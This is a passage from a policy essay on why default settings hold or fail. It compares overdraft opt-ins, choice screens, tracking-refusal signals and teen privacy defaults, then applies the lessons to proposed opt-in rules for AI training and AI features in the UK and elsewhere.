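Some economists doubt that the people who opted in made a mistake. *CFPB Study of Overdraft Program*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that the regulator could not conclude there was harm without weighing the value of access to credit. Someone with no savings and no credit card may prefer a $34 fee to leaving the supermarket without food. This probably describes some customers, but it does not explain the $442 well, because most of that money did not buy any additional credit.

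In *Nudges That Fail* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two main reasons why defaults fail. Either people already have strong preferences, or someone with the opposite aim steers them back with what he calls a "counternudge". Both could apply to overdrafts. The distinction matters for policy because a default that people reject for good reasons should not be reinforced.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, go further and argue that a default can be slippery even without a hostile company. People tend to keep a default when switching takes a lot of effort, but when the hard part is learning enough to decide well, they may skip the learning and switch on a hunch. They note that about 60% of employees left the old pension default of saving nothing, and that a similar share left the common default of saving 3%, mostly without the knowledge needed to choose a rate.

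This seems to contradict the finding that people keep defaults to avoid the mental effort of choosing, but both can be true if the result depends on whether people have to answer. They can put off thinking about a setting indefinitely if nobody asks, but a yes-or-no box makes them click something, and guessing is quicker than finding out. An opt-in rule for AI training would keep most people out while the setting stayed in a menu, but far fewer once the company put the question on the screen.

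The legal scholar Natasha Sarin prefers warnings to bans like those Willis and others propose. A text message just before a fee reaches people while they can still act and does not rely on their remembering a notice. Experiments at large British banks support the idea. *Sending out an SMS: Automatic Enrollment Experiments for Overdraft Alerts* found that signing customers up for such messages by default cut charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17–19%. The default held because customers had no reason to leave it and banks had no easy way to talk them out of it. However, more than four-fifths of the charges remained.

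The United States has since tried stricter measures and abandoned them. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-05* (2024), the CFPB warned about "phantom opt-ins", in which banks charged customers without proof that they had agreed. The agency withdrew that guidance in May 2025. It had also issued a rule that would have capped many overdraft fees at $5 or the bank's costs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals CFPB’s Overdraft Rule* (2025), Congress repealed the cap before it could take effect that October. Defaults are politically easier to keep than price limits, which is one reason governments choose them even where a limit would protect people better.

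### Choice screens

A choice screen asks people to pick a provider instead of giving them a preset one. The first prominent example followed a European competition case against Microsoft for supplying its Internet Explorer browser with Windows. From March 2010, Microsoft had to show European users a list of rival browsers. Internet Explorer's share in Europe fell afterwards, but it was already falling, and Google was heavily promoting its new Chrome browser. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the screen worked.

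A Windows 7 update left out the browser choice screen from May 2011 to July 2012, and about 15 million people did not see it. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The European Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. A rule that depends on a company showing people something needs regular checks that the company is doing so.

Google added a screen for choosing a search engine to new Android phones in Europe in March 2020, after the European Commission ruled against it in 2018. At first it auctioned places on the screen. Smaller search engines objected that the auction favoured companies that earned the most from each user, and in 2021 Google made the places free and listed more search engines. Google's share of mobile searches in Europe still stayed well above 90%. The screen appeared only when someone set up a new phone, so most people did not see it in a given year, and many who did wanted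 Google.

Russia had a different result. After a 2017 settlement, Google offered Android users there a choice of search engine, including people who already owned a phone. The share of Android searches made on Yandex, a Russian search engine, rose from under 40% to more than half in about two years. Yandex was already popular on computers, so the choice screen removed an obstacle for many people who wanted to use it, but could not have created that demand.

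Since March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show choice screens on phones. Small browsers reported quick gains. Brave said its daily installations on European iPhones rose from about 8,000 to 11,000. The extra 3,000 a day, about 1.1 million a year, is a large gain for Brave but a small change to competition in a bloc of roughly 450 million people. Some people who installed the browser may also not have kept using it.

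These cases only partly fit Willis's conditions. Google opposes the screens and can influence their design, but most people are not confused about what a search engine does, and many prefer Google. In the American search experiment, an active choice hardly helped Bing, which also suggests that many people prefer Google. Choice screens have changed little mainly because of strong existing preferences, the first of Sunstein's two reasons.

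### Adding AI assistants to the list

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is trying to improve the design. In October 2025 it gave Google a special regulatory status in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on the company's conduct. Google handles more than 90% of British searches, according to a CMA estimate cited in Free Malaysia Today's *UK proposes to let websites refuse Google AI search* (2026). In January the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) proposed choice screens on Android phones and in Chrome. Campaigners had asked for these screens, which were among the highest priorities in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025).

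The CMA strengthened the plan on September 23. *UK regulator toughens Google choice screen proposals as AI assistants rise* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google would have to include AI assistants such as ChatGPT on the choice screen if they met technical and security criteria. People would see the screen when they set up an Android phone or first opened Chrome, and again every year. Providers on the list would have to credit publishers clearly. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026.

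Google argued in March that yearly screens would annoy people, and proposed a permanent switch in the settings. In its response (2026), Google said it supports the regulator's aims of fairness and choice. But a switch that people must find themselves would do little to weaken the default. With overdrafts, the bank could keep asking until the customer agreed. With yearly screens, the law would instead make Google repeat a question it would prefer not to ask.

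The design of the choice screen could still weaken the rule. *Choice screens and data dreams*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the regulator recognises in its plans that a screen's effect depends heavily on its timing, wording and order. Researchers quoted in the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”* worried that the January version of the rule left Google to decide details such as how many providers to list.

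The choice screen will probably move more people to AI assistants than earlier screens moved to small search engines, because people's preferences between an assistant and a search engine are less settled. Well-known assistants should gain the most users. The screen also lets people choose a provider without letting them choose separately whether to use AI. People who keep Google still get its AI summaries, and those who pick ChatGPT out of curiosity send every later search to a chatbot for up to a year.

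### Signals that refuse tracking

A browser can send every website a signal that the user does not want to be tracked. The first version of this signal, Do Not Track, failed completely, partly because of a dispute about defaults. *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (Zimmeck, 2026) traces Do Not Track from a 2007 proposal by privacy groups to its adoption by browsers. The signal was only a request, which websites could ignore.

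In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The advertising industry had promised to respect signals that users turned on themselves, and it told its members that they could ignore Microsoft's. An editor of the technical standard wrote a change to Apache, a widely used web server, that discarded the signal when it came from Microsoft's browser. Apache's developers reversed the change within weeks. Mozilla kept the signal off by default in Firefox because it thought users should make the choice themselves. California then passed a law, in force from 2014, that required websites to state how they responded to the signal but not to obey it, and most stated that they ignored it.

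Willis used Do Not Track in Internet Explorer 10 as an example of an opposed industry defeating a default. But websites had no duty to obey that default and nobody enforced it, so advertisers ignored it without needing to persuade users to turn it off. The overdraft default failed differently, because it was binding and banks got around it by getting customers to agree to overdrafts.

Most recent American state privacy laws require websites to obey opt-out signals, such as Global Privacy Control, that a person can set a browser to send. A website that receives one must stop selling that person's data or using it for targeted advertising. California enforced this duty in 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signal. California also requires a business to wait 12 months before asking someone who has opted out to change their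 mind. This rule directly addresses the repeated requests that undermined the overdraft default.

Colorado restricts who can switch the opt-out signal on. A browser that comes with a device may not send it by default, even if the maker advertises the device as good for privacy, but a privacy browser that people install themselves may. Colorado requires a refusal to be the person's "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice", which is close to the standard European law sets for consent. Companies don't need comparable evidence before they start selling most kinds of data, so a person who never changes a setting is treated as willing.

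Zimmeck, a computer scientist, argues that the rule against turning the signal on by default is mistaken where a company has promised privacy. If Apple advertises its Safari browser as protecting people from tracking, buyers can reasonably expect the signal to be on, and leaving it off might be a deceptive practice under federal law. In his view, people who use such a browser have already chosen to send the signal. He would still forbid a default signal in browsers sold without that promise.

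The legal argument is stronger than the argument about choice. Many people buy an iPhone for its camera or because their family has one, so advertising is weak evidence of what any one buyer wanted. By the same reasoning, a company that advertised an "AI phone" could claim that every buyer had chosen all its AI features. Zimmeck's case is easier to defend on the ground used for website platforms that refuse AI training, that mistakenly refusing permission does less harm than mistakenly granting it.

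California's rules already treat using a product designed for privacy as choosing to send the opt-out signal, and from 2027 a state law, AB 566, requires browsers to include a setting for it. The law should let everyone refuse, but it will not make refusal common. Google sells advertising and makes Chrome, so it has little reason to promote the setting. Uptake will probably be high in browsers whose makers turn it on or recommend it, and low in Chrome.

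### Private accounts for teenagers

The UK Children's Code, issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gave companies until September 2021 to comply. Online services that under-18s are likely to use must default to high privacy unless they have a compelling reason not to, and must generally keep location tracking and profiling off. They must not use designs that push children to weaken their privacy. The American overdraft rule put much looser limits on how banks could present the choice.

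In 2021, TikTok made accounts held by 13- to 15-year-olds private by default, Instagram did the same for new accounts held by under-16s, and YouTube did so for teenagers' uploads. The timing suggests that the Code played a part. But the companies also made many of these changes outside Britain and were under pressure from American politicians, so the changes cannot be credited to the Code alone.

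Most teenagers kept the new settings, according to the companies. Instagram said that eight in ten accepted the private default in tests. In 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which add limits on messages and content and require under-16s to get a parent's permission to loosen them. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the restrictions. The settings differ, but the need for a parent's permission is a more likely reason for the higher figure than a change in teenagers' preferences.

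Independent evidence is less favourable. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer working with academic researchers and campaign groups, published tests of 47 Instagram safety tools for teenagers. They judged 30 to be missing or ineffective and eight to work as described. Meta called the report misleading. The groups campaign for stricter regulation, but others can repeat their method, which was to open test accounts and try the tools. Such failures do not show up in opt-out rates, because a teenager can leave on a protection that does not work.

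A default for children also reaches only the children whose age the company knows. In 2022 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an account that listed them as adults. If that share applied to Instagram, and 97% of the rest kept the default, only about 65% of the children would have the default setting. Companies have since begun to look for false ages, so the default may reach more children now.

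### What Britain has required of AI products

The first binding British rule on AI search protects publishers. On June 3, 2026, the CMA required Google to let websites opt out of its AI search features and to credit their content more clearly (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). Before this, publishers that wanted to appear in ordinary search results had little control over whether Google's AI used their articles. Google had said in January that it was exploring such a control, but that the control must not make search "fragmented or confusing".

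The rule leaves the default on, so a site that does nothing stays in. When the CMA first proposed the rule, the Exeter researchers doubted that an opt-out would work unless Google used separate programs to collect pages for search and for AI. With a single program, a publisher that opts out must trust Google to use its pages for search but not for AI.

Publishers are less confused than bank customers and know what they want, so Willis's last two conditions mostly do not apply. But a publisher that refuses alone may achieve little. If one newspaper leaves, Google can summarise the story from others, and the newspaper loses its link in the summary without getting its readers back. Large publishers, which can act together or negotiate, are likely to use the control most. Refusals of AI training are likewise far more common among the most popular websites. The CMA's fair ranking rule of June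 17 also matters, because a publisher will not opt out if it fears disappearing from ordinary results.

Regulators have been gentler with Meta's personal agent, Muse, which launched in Britain on November 24. Muse can send emails and buy things if the user allows it, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026). In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold says the regulator told Meta that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

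Two other regulators issued statements the same day (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). Meta revised Muse's terms after talks with the CMA, but the CMA did not publish which clauses had changed, according to *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (Radar Digital, 2026). The Financial Conduct Authority warned that a company cannot escape financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider (The News International, 2026, *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight*).

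None of the three statements sets a default. The ICO's reference to the wider public is the most promising part because it covers bystanders. Bystanders have no Muse settings, so Meta would have to give them some other form of control, and the ICO does not say what that would be. A voluntary scheme can reveal problems early, but outsiders cannot judge it unless the ICO publishes what Meta reports.

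Italy's competition authority has challenged a preset AI feature more directly. In July 2025 it began investigating whether Meta had abused its market power by building its AI assistant into WhatsApp without asking users. That December, in the same case, it ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival chatbots off the service. The case shows a limit of using competition law to regulate defaults, since a company can satisfy a demand for fair competition by admitting other assistants while leaving its own switched on.

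### Where a rule on AI features would hold

The table applies Willis's conditions to four rules that a government might adopt. The forecasts are inferences from the cases above.

| Possible rule | Does the company oppose it? | Can it ask the user directly? | Is the user unsure? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on chats or code without opt-in | Strongly | Every day | Usually | Leaks unless the law limits requests |
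| Email summaries off until the user turns them on | Yes | Every day | Less so after seeing one | Many opt in, some because they want summaries |
| AI off in workplace accounts until the employer approves it | Yes | Mostly through an administrator | Less so at large employers | Holds at large employers |
| AI off in children's accounts | Yes | Every day | Usually | Holds where a parent must approve a change |

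An opt-in rule for training comes closest to the overdraft case. Companies want the data, users find the subject obscure, and the question takes one click to answer. Suppose that a company asks once a month and that each request persuades 5% of the people who have not yet agreed. After n requests, the share who have agreed is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 46% after a year and 84% after three. With one request a year, it would be 5% after the first request and 14% after the third. The most willing people would agree first, so later requests should persuade fewer than 5%, although irritation could push the figure the other way, as it did with the banks. (The 5% is invented.) A limit like California's 12-month wait would therefore do more to protect the default than a longer explanation of AI training.

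Companies could also reward people for agreeing. GitHub gives users who opt out of training the same features as everyone else, but if it had to ask first, it would have a reason to offer extra features to those who agreed. The overdraft rule banned banks from offering different terms to customers who refused, but Willis found that banks did so anyway, for instance by letting customers who agreed cover a shortfall by the end of the day. A ban on rewards would therefore need enforcement.

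Under an opt-in rule for email summaries, people who agree should be more likely to want the feature, because anyone who has seen a few summaries can judge them. Bundling is the greater risk, because a German Gmail user who wants the inbox tabs has to accept the summaries too. A rule that required a separate switch for each feature would prevent this.

Employees have a protection against defaults that consumers lack, because an administrator stands between them and the company that makes the software. Willis notes that defaults and marketing both have less influence over people who understand the options. A large employer with its own legal and security staff can refuse a feature and keep it off. A shop with four employees usually has no such staff, and its owner is in much the same position as a bank customer. The rule would also have to cover replacements and new features, since GitHub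 has switched on functions that administrators had left unconfigured.

Requiring a parent's approval to change the default settings on a child's account makes switching harder, and means the company's requests to switch must persuade a parent as well as the child. It would not help children who have registered as adults, and parents may approve a change to end an argument.

A regulator could detect workarounds by comparing companies, as the CFPB did with banks. If 16% of one company's users agreed to AI training and 66% of a similar company's users did, the difference would justify examining the second company's prompts, even if they all complied with the wording of the law.
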